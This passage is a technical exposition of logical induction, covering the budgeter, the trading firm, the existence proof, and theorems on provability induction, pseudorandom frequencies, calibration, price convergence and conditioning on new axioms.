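The budgeter scales down at most one order per trader. If an order is too large for the budget in some plausible world, the trader's original net worth falls below −b in that world, and step 1 blocks every later order, even if the deductive process eventually rules that world out.

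The proof uses two facts about the budgeter. A trader whose plausible net worths always stay above −b trades exactly as it would without a budget, and a budgeted trader's plausible net worth never falls below −b. The second holds because, until the day of the scaled order, the budgeted trader has the same net worth as the original trader, which is above −b. The scaled order costs it at most its remaining funds in each plausible world. After that it makes no more trades, and new theorems can only remove plausible worlds, so its lowest plausible net worth cannot fall any further.

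The trader in the earlier example buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" a day at a constant price of 50 cents, and the deductive process lists the sentence only on day 1,000. With a budget of 5 dollars, the trader has nothing left after ten days in worlds where the sentence is false, so it stops trading. With a budget of 500 dollars, it can keep buying forever, because its largest loss is 499.50 dollars.

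The trader that buys one share of "1 + 1 = 3" each day for a dollar eventually runs out of money, even if its budget is large. A budget of 500 dollars lasts 500 days, after which the trader no longer affects the price.

### The trading firm

The trading firm needs a list of all polynomial-time traders. No program can determine, for every program, whether it runs in polynomial time, so the firm instead lists all pairs of a program M and a polynomial f. On day n, the trader for a given pair runs M on the input n for at most f(n) steps. If M outputs a valid trading strategy in that time, the trader uses it, and otherwise it doesn't trade. Every trader on this list runs in polynomial time, and every polynomial-time trader appears at least once, paired with a polynomial that allows it enough time.

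The firm admits trader number k on day k, so it handles only n traders on day n. It trades for each of them with every whole-number budget b = 1, 2, 3, …, and multiplies the order of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. IssaRice notes that whole numbers suffice because the budgets only have to become large enough for every trader that deserves one.

There are infinitely many budgets, but the firm can still write down its order. It first calculates, from the formulas of the first n traders, a whole number C larger than any amount they could have lost by day n, whatever the prices. It can do this because all prices lie between 0 and 1. A budget b greater than C doesn't affect the order, so all the versions of trader k with such budgets place the same order, and their weights add up to 2^(−k−C). For each of the n traders, the firm therefore needs C budgeted orders and one unlimited order.

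The weights also keep the firm's losses finite. Trader k with budget b never loses more than b dollars in a plausible world, so it costs the firm at most b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars. For a fixed k, the sum over all budgets is

2⁻ᵏ × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2⁻ᵏ × 2.

The numbers 2⁻ᵏ add up to 1, so the firm never loses more than two dollars in any plausible world.

### The existence proof

The complete algorithm computes the prices Pₙ for day n in two steps. First, the trading firm uses the earlier prices and the deductive process to write its order as a formula in which only the prices for day n are unknown. The market maker then searches for prices at which this order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world, with every sentence the firm doesn't trade priced at 0.

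Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is a logical inductor by showing that if any trader exploited the market, the firm would too.

1. Suppose that some polynomial-time trader exploits the market. It is on the firm's list, say as number k.
2. The firm leaves out this trader's orders from before day k. There are only finitely many of them, so they change its net worth by a bounded amount, and the trader still exploits the market without them.
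3. The trader's plausible net worths now have a lower bound. Choose a whole number b such that they all lie above −b. With a budget of b, the trader places exactly the same orders, so the budgeted version exploits the market too.
4. The firm's order includes this version with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. All the other versions together lose at most two dollars in any plausible world. The firm's net worth is therefore at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times the net worth of this version, minus 2.
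5. The version's plausible net worths have no upper bound, so the firm's have none either. They are also never below −2, so the firm exploits the market.
6. But the market maker set the prices against the firm, so the firm's net worth is below one dollar in every world on every day. This is a contradiction, and therefore no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

The proof also gives a limit on how much each trader can win. Since the firm's net worth stays below 1, step 4 implies that trader k with budget b never has a plausible net worth of 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars or more. For trader 5 with a budget of 10 dollars, this is 98,304 dollars. The limit doubles with each place on the list and each additional dollar of budget, so it is extremely large for most traders.

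The market maker can handle any computable trader, so the construction works even though the trading firm needs far more than polynomial time. The same method would not produce a market that withstands all computable traders, because the firm would need a list of exactly those programs that output a strategy every day. No program can produce that list, since it would have to leave out every program that runs forever on some day.

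### How theorems move the prices

The budgeter is the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process. A theorem affects the prices by removing plausible worlds, which changes how much the traders can still spend.

In the example of A and B, suppose the deductive process has already listed "A or B". One trader, the arbitrageur, buys 10 × max(0, 1 − a − b) shares of each sentence. Another, the doubter, orders 0.3 − a shares of A and 0.3 − b shares of B. The firm consists of only these two traders, with equal weights and a budget of one dollar each. Their combined order is zero when both prices are 10.3/21, or about 49 cents. If the arbitrageur's multiplier were 1 instead of 10, both prices would be about 43 cents, so a larger multiplier brings the sum of the prices closer to a dollar.

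At 49 cents the doubter sells about 0.19 shares of each sentence. In the plausible worlds where only one of A and B is true, it loses less than half a cent a day, but where both are true it loses about 19 cents. It can therefore afford five days of trading and a small part of its order on the sixth. The arbitrageur gains in every plausible world, so it never has to stop.

Before the deductive process lists "A or B", the doubter stands to gain in a plausible world where A and B are both false. Listing "A or B" rules out that world, and the doubter soon runs out of money.

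Once only the arbitrageur is left, any prices with a + b ≥ 1 are acceptable, and the market maker uses the first such pair it finds. It may even set a = 0 and b = 1 if it tries that pair before a = 1 and b = 0. In the full algorithm, other traders also influence how the probability is divided between A and B, but the order in which the market maker tries candidate prices can still affect the result.

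### The consistency checks and their cost

The market maker requires the firm's gain to be small under every assignment of truth values, including contradictory ones, so it can calculate the gain from each sentence separately. It finds the gain if the sentence is true and if it is false, takes the larger number, and adds up the results. For k sentences, this takes 2k small calculations for each candidate, instead of one for each of the 2ᵏ assignments. The computation is long mainly because there are so many candidates.

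The budgeter checks consistency when it looks for past worlds where the trader used up its budget, and again when it scales today's order. Both times it finds which combinations of truth values the traded sentences can have in a plausible world. It does this with a finite propositional check. It tries all assignments of truth values to the units in the traded sentences and in the theorems of the list Lₙ (or, for an earlier day m, the list Lₘ), and keeps those that make every listed theorem true.

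Each additional unit doubles the number of assignments. In the standard example, where Lₙ contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters, the number of units can grow exponentially with n, so the number of assignments may grow doubly exponentially. The check requires less computation if the deductive process lists fewer theorems each day, and the existence proof also covers such a process.

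The budgeter has to solve the general problem of propositional consistency, for which no polynomial-time method is known. For example, if a trader's only holding is one share of X bought for 50 cents, the budgeter must check whether Lₙ is propositionally consistent with "not X" to find out whether the trader can still lose the 50 cents.

Scaling today's order requires additional computation. The worst plausible world for the trader depends on prices that are still unknown, so the budgeter's formula needs a term for each possible combination of truth values. With s traded sentences, the formula can have as many as 2ˢ terms.

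The trading firm doesn't check consistency itself, but it uses the budgeter many times. A polynomial-time trader can order 10ⁿ shares on day n, because writing this number takes only n + 1 digits. The number C must then exceed the loss such an order could cause, so the firm may have to apply more than 10ⁿ budgets to a single trader.

If PA were inconsistent, the budgeter would eventually have no plausible worlds left. The program needs a rule for that case, such as leaving the order unchanged. Any computable rule works, since every market counts as a logical inductor for an inconsistent theory.

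The budgeter counts a trader's losses in every world that passes today's check, even those that contradict a theorem the deductive process has not yet listed. It can therefore stop a trader whose bets were right. But if the trader's losses in all such worlds stay within some fixed limit, the firm also runs a version of it with a budget above that limit, and this version keeps trading until the deductive process lists the relevant theorems.

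## What a logical inductor learns before proofs arrive

The logical induction criterion requires only that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and it doesn't mention patterns or frequencies. To prove that a logical inductor learns a pattern, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that its prices keep missing the pattern, then construct a trader that profits from the error. If this trader runs in polynomial time, places orders that depend continuously on prices, and can lose only a limited amount, it exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion. The prices must therefore follow the pattern from some day on. The argument doesn't depend on how the market was built, so it applies to every logical inductor over a consistent theory.

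### Theorems that are easy to list

Suppose a program called prg takes a number n, runs for an extremely long time and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove that it does so for every n. Let Cₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". PA proves each individual Cₙ. Writing down Cₙ takes only a moment, even if the run that proves it would take longer than the age of the universe.

The provability induction theorem covers this case. If a program can write down the nth theorem in a sequence in time polynomial in n, then the price of that theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If the sentences in the sequence are all refutable instead, the price approaches 0.

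To prove this for prg, suppose that on infinitely many days n the price of Cₙ is below 90 cents. Consider a trader that does the following on day n:

1. It adds up the shares it has bought in earlier claims that it has not yet found to be settled, and subtracts the total from 1. The result is today's allowance.
2. If Cₙ costs 90 cents or less, it spends the whole allowance on shares of Cₙ. If Cₙ costs 95 cents or more, it buys nothing. Between these prices it reduces its order steadily, which keeps the order continuous.

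An allowance of 0.4 lets the trader buy 0.4 shares. The trader never holds more than one unsettled share, so its net worth never falls below −95 cents. PA eventually proves each Cₙ, which frees the allowance, and by assumption the price will drop below 90 cents on some later day. The trader therefore keeps buying shares and gains at least 5 cents on each, so it exploits the market.

The trader also has to detect when a claim is settled. Checking whether a sentence is true in every plausible world can take exponential time, and the trader has only polynomial time. So on day n it runs the check for each day up to n, but gives each check only n steps. It may detect a proof long after the deductive process has listed it, which delays the next purchase but doesn't reduce the profit.

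The trader bets that the pattern will continue, without examining the code of prg or having any evidence that it will. Other traders bet in the same way that prg always outputs 0 or 1, and they lose money on any share they buy in a claim where the output turns out to be 2. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the source of the theorems to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced results without proofs, and the market to his colleague G. H. Hardy, who checked them. After Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he could begin to trust new ones that he was still far from being able to prove.

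### Timely learning

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … to the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in a timely manner if the price of φₙ on day n gets arbitrarily close to pₙ. That is, for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

For example, suppose the deductive process needs 1 day to prove C₁, 10 days to prove C₂, 100 days to prove C₃ and so on. It proves C₂₀ on day 10¹⁹. If the market has learned the pattern by day 20, C₂₀ already has a price near 1 on that day. The definition doesn't limit how long the market may take to learn the pattern.

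Schedules other than comparing the nth sentence with the nth day would give much the same result. The even-numbered claims C₂, C₄, C₆, … and the odd-numbered ones each form a sequence of theorems that a program can list quickly. Applying provability induction to both sequences shows that the market eventually assigns probability near 1 to at least two new claims a day. The same reasoning works for n² claims by day n, or any other polynomial number.

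Once prices reflect such a pattern, they continue to reflect it. Suppose a program can quickly compute numbers p₁, p₂, p₃, …, and the limiting price of φₙ gets arbitrarily close to pₙ as n grows. Then for large n, the price of φₙ stays close to pₙ on every day from day n onward. Under a related theorem, the market cannot keep delaying corrections. If every φₙ reaches a price of at least 70 cents at some point after day n, then for large n its price on day n must be at least about 70 cents. Otherwise a trader could buy on day n and resell at the higher price.

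PA cannot prove the general claim "prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2". A logical inductor's limiting price for any unprovable sentence is below 1, so the general claim does not become certain, no matter how many of its instances have prices near 1.

### The Benford test

Provability induction doesn't help with a sequence in which some sentences are true, others are false, and nobody can quickly tell which. A sensible reasoner would then use the frequency of true sentences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), a group that overlaps with the inventors of logical induction, had already studied this problem separately in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*. The paper proposes a test based on Benford's law, under which the first digit of numbers in many collections is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30% of the numbers begin with 1, and fewer than 5% with 9.

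The powers of 3 provably follow this law. The first digit of 3ᵏ is 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2, and as k increases these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The test uses powers of 3 that are far too large to compute. In arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and probably no one will ever know its first digit. The nth sentence in the test is "the first digit of 3↑…↑3, with n arrows, is a 1". An algorithm passes the Benford test if it answers within a certain time limit and its probability for the nth sentence approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, as n grows. The time limit is generous, but for large n it is too short to compute the number.

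An algorithm could pass the test simply by having 0.301 written into its code, so passing is interesting only if the algorithm finds the number by a general method. The test also depends on two conjectures, that these particular powers of 3 follow Benford's law and that no quick method predicts their first digits better than the overall frequency does.

Garrabrant and colleagues make the second conjecture precise. Suppose a program W selects some of the sentences, within a time limit. Among the first m sentences it selects, let r be the share that are provable. The sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 upward,

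|r − p| < c × (length of W in bits) × √(log log m) / √m.

The right-hand side shrinks as m grows, falling by a factor of about nine between m = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000. It has to shrink slowly enough to allow for chance variation, and the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random sums stray from their averages, gives the right rate. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will make an unusual selection by chance. If independent flips of a biased coin decided which sentences were provable, the sequence would satisfy the condition with probability 1.

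The algorithm tries to find the right group of similar sentences for a given sentence. It considers short programs X that accept the sentence, each of which defines a possible reference class. It also considers short programs Y that accept the sentence and define a narrower group within that class, where the frequency might be different. For each pair, it goes through the earlier sentences that both programs accept, stopping at the first one it cannot settle in time. Let Q be the number of sentences settled and F the share of them that are provable. The algorithm then scores each candidate probability p by the larger of

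- the length of X, and
- |F − p| × √Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q)).

A low score means that a simple reference class supports p and the narrower group doesn't contradict it. For each p, the algorithm finds the lowest score any X achieves against each Y, then takes the highest of these scores. It returns the p for which this highest score is smallest.

Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises the pattern. If a candidate is close to p, its score with Z as the reference class stays below some constant C for every Y, by the definition of an irreducible pattern. For a candidate that is wrong by at least ε, let Y be Z. Any X longer than C already has too high a score, which leaves only finitely many shorter ones. For each of these, F approaches p as Q grows, so the second number in the score eventually exceeds C as well.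 The algorithm therefore returns a probability within ε of p for late enough sentences.

This algorithm gives each sentence one probability and never revises it. The preprint of the same work, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), gets around this by adding double negations. The algorithm has more time for longer sentences, so one can look at its probabilities for X, "not not X", "not not not not X" and so on. These approach 1 if X is provable and 0 if X is refutable. If X is independent, it isn't clear that they approach any limit. The preprint leaves open whether any machine can pass the general form of the test and also converge in this way to a coherent assignment.

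### Frequencies in a logical inductor

A logical inductor revises its prices every day, and they become coherent in the limit. It also learns frequencies, though the theorem uses a different definition of apparent randomness that refers to the market's own prices.

A sequence of sentences that PA proves or refutes is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every allowed weighting, the weighted share of true sentences approaches p. A weighting gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. A weighting that uses only 0 and 1 selects an infinite subsequence. The weights may depend on the market's prices, but only through continuous formulas that polynomial-time traders can use. So in a pseudorandom sequence, no such trader can pick out a subsequence where the sentences are true more often or less often than in the sequence as a whole.

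Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can quickly list a pseudorandom sequence of sentences in which the frequency of true sentences is p, then the logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches p as n grows.

The proof uses the same kind of trader as before. Suppose p is 10%, but the price of the nth sentence is below 6 cents on infinitely many days. The trader buys its full allowance at 6 cents or less and nothing at 8 cents or more, and holds at most one unsettled share. The amounts it buys are a weighting of the permitted kind, since it computes them in polynomial time from the prices and they add up to infinity. Because the sequence is pseudorandom, about 10% of the shares it buys must pay a dollar, though this time the rest will be worthless. It pays at most 8 cents for each share, so in the long run it gains an average of about 2 cents or more per share.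 Since an unlucky start can cost it only a finite amount and its unsettled holdings are limited, it exploits the market. If the price is too high on infinitely many days, a trader that sells makes the profit instead.

Provability induction is the special case p = 1. Every sentence in a sequence of theorems is true, so every weighting gives a frequency of 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences in which the nth is the claim that digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. The sentences are short, and each one is provable or refutable. If there is no good way to predict these digits, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10% as n grows. Later, when the market has the resources to settle the sentence, its price moves to 0 or 1.

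The function has to grow this fast because the weights may depend on the market's prices. A logical inductor takes far more than polynomial time to compute each day's prices. If the nth sentence were about the 10ⁿth digit instead, the market might be able to calculate the digit by day n, and its prices could reveal the answer.

The result assumes that these digits are unpredictable, which nobody has proved. If someone found a quick test that split the positions into two halves, with 7s making up 16% of one half and 4% of the other, a price of 10% would be wrong for both. A trader could buy in the first half and sell in the second. A stronger version of the theorem covers frequencies that vary from sentence to sentence. Under that version, the prices would approach 16% and 4%, provided nobody could predict the digits any better.

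The theorem also concerns whole sequences, so it doesn't fix the probability for a particular digit on a particular day. Even so, it gives the probability of 1/10 that coherence forbids and that the modified version of Demski's prior was never shown to reach.

### Relations between claims

Frequencies are less useful when there is partial evidence. Suppose prg(n) tends to be 2 whenever another program, helper(n), outputs 17. The probabilities of "prg(n) is 0", "prg(n) is 1" and "prg(n) is 2" should shift as the reasoner learns about helper. The right values along the way are hard to determine, but they should at least add up to 1.

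The approximation to the modified version of Demski's prior already achieves this, because it is inductively coherent. In full, the definition by Garrabrant and colleagues has three conditions:

1. The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If a program quickly lists sentences and each one provably implies the next, then the probability of the nth sentence on day n converges.
3. If a program quickly lists triples of sentences, and PA proves that exactly one sentence in each triple is true, then the three probabilities in the nth triple on day n have a sum that approaches 1.

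The guarantees for theorems and for equivalent sentences follow from the first and third conditions. For theorems, we fill the other two places in each triple with "0 = 1". For equivalent sentences X and Y, we compare the triple X, "not X", "0 = 1" with the triple Y, "not X", "0 = 1".

Larger groups follow by combining smaller ones. Suppose exactly one of W, X, Y and Z is true.

- The probabilities of W, X and "Y or Z" add up to about 1.
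- The probabilities of Y, Z and "neither Y nor Z" add up to about 1.
- The probabilities of "Y or Z" and "neither Y nor Z" add up to about 1.

Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third shows that the probabilities of W, X, Y and Z add up to about 1.

The approximation satisfies the third condition because of how it builds its random sets of sentences. On a late enough day, a set almost certainly contains the theorem "exactly one of these three is true" and, for each of the three sentences, either the sentence or its negation. The approximation also rejects any contradiction with a short enough proof, so almost every set contains exactly one of the three sentences. Their probabilities of being in the set therefore add up to about 1.

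In a logical inductor, a trader enforces the same rule. Suppose on day n the three claims about prg(n) cost 50, 40 and 30 cents, for a total of $1.20. The trader sells one share of each. Exactly one of the claims is true, so the trader will owe one dollar and keep 20 cents, whatever prg outputs. If the prices total 85 cents, the trader buys one share of each and gains 15 cents.

After each trade, the trader waits until the deductive process has ruled out every world except those where exactly one of the three claims is true. This keeps its possible losses bounded. If the sum of the prices on day n differed from 1 by some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a continuous version of this trader would exploit the market. The sum must therefore approach 1, even though nobody yet knows which claim is true and PA has no general proof that prg is limited to these outputs.

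Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to every linear relation between truth values that a program can list quickly, provided the coefficients stay within a fixed bound. If "Aₙ or Bₙ" is a theorem for every n, the prices of Aₙ and Bₙ on day n must add up to at least about 1. If helper(n) can report an error only when prg(n) is 0, the price of "prg(n) is 0" must be at least about as high as the price of "helper(n) reports an error". If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices must add up to about 3, even if new evidence changes the individual prices.

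The theorem also covers relations that logic doesn't require. Suppose Xₙ and Yₙ are independent of PA, and the limiting price of Xₙ approaches twice that of Yₙ as n grows. Then the prices on day n must approach the same ratio, as long as the price of Yₙ doesn't approach 0.

Every logical inductor is therefore inductively coherent. The first and third conditions are relations of the kind just described. The second concerns sequences in which each sentence implies the next. The limiting prices never fall along such a sequence and never exceed 1, so they converge, and the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the same number.

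### Calibration

The results so far show that prices follow a given pattern. One can also ask whether the prices are well calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 80% of the claims they call 80% likely turn out to be true, and similarly for every other percentage.

Calibration is easy to fake. Suppose a forecaster has called 100 claims 80% likely, and only 70 were true. She can take another 50 claims that she knows to be true and call those 80% likely as well. Her record is now 120 out of 150, which is 80%, although her forecasts have become worse.

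A stronger requirement is that there should be no efficient way to find a group of sentences whose prices are too high or too low on average. Garrabrant and colleagues call this unbiasedness. Take any sequence of provable or refutable sentences that a program can list quickly, and any weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandom sequences. For each n, calculate the weighted average of

price of φᵢ on day i − truth value of φᵢ

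over the first n sentences, where the truth value is 1 for a theorem and 0 for a refutable sentence. They prove that this average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If it converges, its limit is therefore 0.

Calibration follows if we choose the weights to pick out the sentences priced between, say, 79% and 81%. If there are infinitely many of these sentences and the share of them that are true converges, it converges to a number in that range.

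The average error changes by smaller and smaller steps as the total weight grows, so it cannot keep jumping over 0. If it didn't keep returning to 0, it would eventually stay above some positive number or below some negative one. The market would then be overcharging or undercharging in the long run, and a trader that sells or buys in proportion to the weights could profit. (A full proof also has to keep the trader's unsettled bets within a budget.)

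### Clusters

The average error may not converge even if the prices are sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with clusters of sentences whose sizes are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the first cluster is equivalent to "digit number Ack(1, 1) of π is even", each in the second to "digit number Ack(2, 2) of π is even", and so on. Someone who cannot predict these digits should price each sentence at 50%.

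Each cluster is so large that when it ends, it contains just over 90% of all the sentences so far. More than 90% of the sentences up to that point are therefore true if the cluster's digit is even, and fewer than 10% if it is odd. As long as even and odd digits both keep turning up, the share of true sentences keeps swinging between these extremes. A forecaster who always says 50% looks well calibrated only when the share passes through 50%. This happens infinitely often, and the theorem guarantees no more than that.

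One could try to correct for the dependence by asking how likely each sentence is given the truth values of the earlier ones, but we want the price of the sentence on its own. Recovering that price for the nth sentence would require combining 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases, one for each possible history, and the small errors in so many cases could make the result useless.

The errors do average out when feedback arrives in time. Suppose we give weight only to sentences in the sequence that are so far apart that a program can work out whether each one is true before the market prices the next. The program's running time may be at most proportional to the number of the day on which the next sentence comes up. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the weighted average error then converges to 0. With the clusters, we would choose one sentence, wait until the program could have calculated its digit, and then choose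 another. Many whole clusters go by in between, so the chosen sentences depend on different digits.

Feedback lets a trader adjust its stakes to its wealth. Suppose a trader starts with one dollar and, for each chosen sentence, buys 0.025 shares per dollar that it currently has. By the time the next sentence comes up, a polynomial-time program can determine whether the previous one was true. Provability induction has therefore brought its price close to 0 or 1, at least from some point on, and the trader can sell its shares for roughly what they are worth. If t is the truth value and p the price it paid, each round multiplies its wealth by about

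1 + 0.025 × (t − p).

The trader's wealth stays positive, so it can never lose more than the dollar it started with. Suppose that after 10,000 sentences the prices have been 5 cents too low on average. The logarithm of the trader's wealth is then at least about 10,000 × (0.025 × 0.05 − 0.025²) = 6.25, so it has more than $500, regardless of the order of its gains and losses. If the average error returned to 5 cents infinitely often, the trader's wealth would have no upper bound. The same argument applies to prices that are too high, with a trader that sells instead of buying.

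Without feedback, the trader wouldn't know how much it could afford to stake. Within a cluster, it would have to place thousands or millions of bets on the same digit before learning any of the results.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor assigns the right probabilities to the cluster sentences, despite its poor calibration record. The sequence is not pseudorandom in the original sense, because the share of true sentences doesn't converge when every sentence has weight 1. They therefore weaken the definition to consider only patient weightings, which, for a given function f, keep the total weight on the sentences from day n to day f(n) below a fixed bound. If f(n) is late enough for the digit behind the nth sentence to be known, no cluster can dominate the average, however many sentences it contains.

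If the digits are unpredictable, the share of true sentences under every patient weighting approaches 1/2. The theorem on frequencies still holds with this weaker definition, because its trader can wait until day f(n) to count a purchase made on day n as settled. The price of the nth cluster sentence on day n therefore approaches 50%.

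## What a logical inductor believes about consistency and about itself

The theorems on timely learning concern sequences of sentences, with the nth sentence priced on day n. We can also fix one sentence and follow its price from day to day. The price of "1 + 1 = 2" should approach a dollar. PA neither proves nor disproves Con(PA), so it is less clear how the price of Con(PA) should behave, or whether it converges at all.

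### Prices converge

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges. Suppose the price of X doesn't. Then there are two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, such that the price falls below the lower one and rises above the higher one infinitely often. A trader can use this to buy low and sell high:

1. Below 40 cents, it buys as much of X as it needs to own exactly one share.
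2. Above 60 cents, it sells everything it owns.
3. Between 40 and 45 cents it reduces its purchases steadily to zero, and between 55 and 60 cents it increases its sales steadily from zero, which keeps its orders continuous.

It pays at most 45 cents for each share and receives at least 55 cents for each share it sells, so its cash in dollars is always at least

0.05 × (shares traded so far) − 0.5 × (shares owned now).

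The trader never owns more than one share, so its net loss never exceeds 50 cents. The number of shares it trades grows without limit, because the price keeps crossing both levels. The trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion.

The limit of one share is essential. A trader that bought 10 shares before its first sale, 100 before its second and 1,000 before its third would also profit every time. But its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

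This trader makes its money from price movements alone, so it profits in every world, whether X is true or false. It doesn't need to wait for a proof, so the argument also works for independent sentences. P∞(X) denotes the limiting price of X.

### The limit is coherent

The limiting prices are also coherent. Suppose PA proves X, but P∞(X) is only 90 cents. From some day s on, the price stays below 95 cents and the listed theorems imply X. A trader that buys one share a day from day s gains at least 5 cents on each, without risk. We may not know s, but the criterion rules out exploitation by any polynomial-time trader, including one with s written into its code. If PA refutes X and the limiting price of X is above 0, a trader can profit by selling shares.

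The last step is to show that the limiting prices add up. Suppose PA proves that X and Y are not both true, and their limiting prices are 30 and 40 cents, but "X or Y" has a limiting price of 80 cents. Once the prices have nearly settled and the listed theorems rule out "X and Y", a trader can sell one share of "X or Y" and buy one share each of X and Y every day. Each time, it receives about 10 cents, and the shares' payoffs cancel in every plausible world. If "X or Y" cost 60 cents, the trader would do the reverse.

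By Gaifman's theorem, P∞ is therefore a probability distribution over the completions of PA. Like Demski's prior, it is a mixture of many completions, whereas Lindenbaum's recipe and consistent guessing each produce only one. As with every other coherent assignment, no algorithm can compute the limiting prices to within 1/4. A logical inductor can only compute each day's prices, which approach them.

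Garrabrant and colleagues think the main appeal of logical induction is what it learns before proofs are found. Coherence in the limit does not distinguish the method, since the approximation to Demski's prior achieves it too.

### Independent sentences

Cromwell's rule is to assign probability 1 only to logical truths and probability 0 only to logical falsehoods. A logical inductor can break this rule on any given day, because the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain the prices of a single day. Its limiting prices satisfy the rule, in that P∞(X) is 1 only if PA proves X and 0 only if PA refutes X.

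The proof of the second half extends the earlier example of an independent sentence whose price halves every day. If the price approaches 0 more slowly, a trader can divide one dollar into amounts of 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, and save each amount until the price is low enough for it to buy a whole share. Every amount eventually buys a share, so the trader exploits the market as before. If the price of an unprovable sentence approaches a dollar, a trader can exploit the market in the same way by selling shares.

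In the example with the axiom "A or B", the theory does not refute "A and B", so "A and B" has a positive limiting price. The limiting prices of A and B add up to 1 plus the limiting price of "A and B", so their sum is above 1. Neither A nor B has a limiting price of 1, because the theory proves neither.

How far the limiting price stays from 0 and 1 depends on how complicated the sentence is. Let κ(X) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print X. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor has a constant C > 0 such that

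- P∞(X) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(X)) for every sentence X that PA does not refute, and
- P∞(X) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(X)) for every sentence X that PA does not prove.

Ten additional bits therefore reduce the guaranteed minimum by a factor of 1,024.

A single trader that deals in all sentences shows why the first bound holds. It runs the universal computer on more and more inputs. When it finds that an input of k bits prints X, it reserves β = 2⁻ᵏ dollars for X. No such input is the beginning of another, so by a standard inequality the reserved amounts add up to at most one dollar. The trader spends half of β if the price of X falls below β/4, a quarter of β if it falls below β/16, an eighth if it falls below β/64, and so on. These purchases yield at least 2, 4 and 8 shares. If no constant C worked, then for any number of shares, some unrefuted sentence would be cheap enough for the trader to buy that many.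 In plausible worlds where that sentence is true, the trader would gain almost one dollar per share, so its net worth would have no upper bound.

### Whole theories

A positive probability for each axiom does not guarantee a positive probability for a theory with infinitely many axioms. A logical inductor over pure logic, with the symbol "∈" added to its language, gives each axiom of ZFC a positive limiting price, because each is consistent with logic. But ZFC has infinitely many axioms, and if they were independent of one another and each had probability 1/2, the probability that they are all true would be zero.

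Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out. If a program can list a set of sentences that are jointly consistent with the reasoner's theory, then for every n, the conjunction of the first n sentences has a limiting price of at least ε, where ε > 0 does not depend on n.

The proof uses a similar trader. If the limiting prices of the conjunctions came arbitrarily close to 0, the trader could buy one share of some conjunction for less than 50 cents, one share of a longer conjunction for less than 25 cents, and so on. The sentences are consistent with one another, so on every day there is a plausible world where each of these shares is worth a dollar. The modified version of Demski's prior achieves the same result by drawing programs that print whole theories.

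### Conditioning on a new axiom

Suppose the reasoner decides to accept a new axiom Y. In ordinary probability theory she would replace P(X) with P(X and Y)/P(Y). She can do the same with each day's prices, and define

Pₙ(X | Y) = Pₙ(X and Y) / Pₙ(Y),

with a value of 1 if the quotient exceeds 1 or if Y has price 0. She needs this cap because the market may not yet reflect what "and" means. If "X and Y" costs 12 cents while Y costs one cent, the quotient is 1,200%.

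Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor over the theory with Y added, mainly because a trader can reproduce a conditional share by trading ordinary ones. Suppose "X and Y" costs 12 cents and Y costs 40 cents, so the conditional price of X is 30 cents. A trader buys one share of "X and Y" and sells 0.3 shares of Y, which covers the purchase. If Y is false, all the shares are worthless and the trader gains nothing. If Y is true, it gains 70 cents when X is true and loses 30 cents when X is false, as if it had bought X for 30 cents. A trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original market.

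It also matters that the limiting price of a consistent sentence Y stays above 0, because conditioning on Y means dividing by its price. If that price could approach 0, the reasoner would have to divide by smaller and smaller numbers, and conditioning could go wrong.

The reasoner can also add one axiom a day and condition on the conjunction of all the axioms so far. This turns a logical inductor over pure logic into a logical inductor over PA. It then has the same proven guarantees for learning arithmetic as any market built for PA from the start.

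### Learning from data

Conditioning also works for observations. We can add new basic sentences b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language that PA's axioms don't mention. These might record coin flips, with bᵢ true if the ith flip is heads. The limiting prices then assign a probability to every finite string of flips.

The standard of comparison is Solomonoff's prior M, also called the universal semimeasure. It is a semimeasure rather than a measure because the universal computer that defines it may stop printing, so the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions can add up to less than the probability of the string itself.

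Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices dominate M. This means that there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every string σ,

P∞(σ) > C × M(σ).

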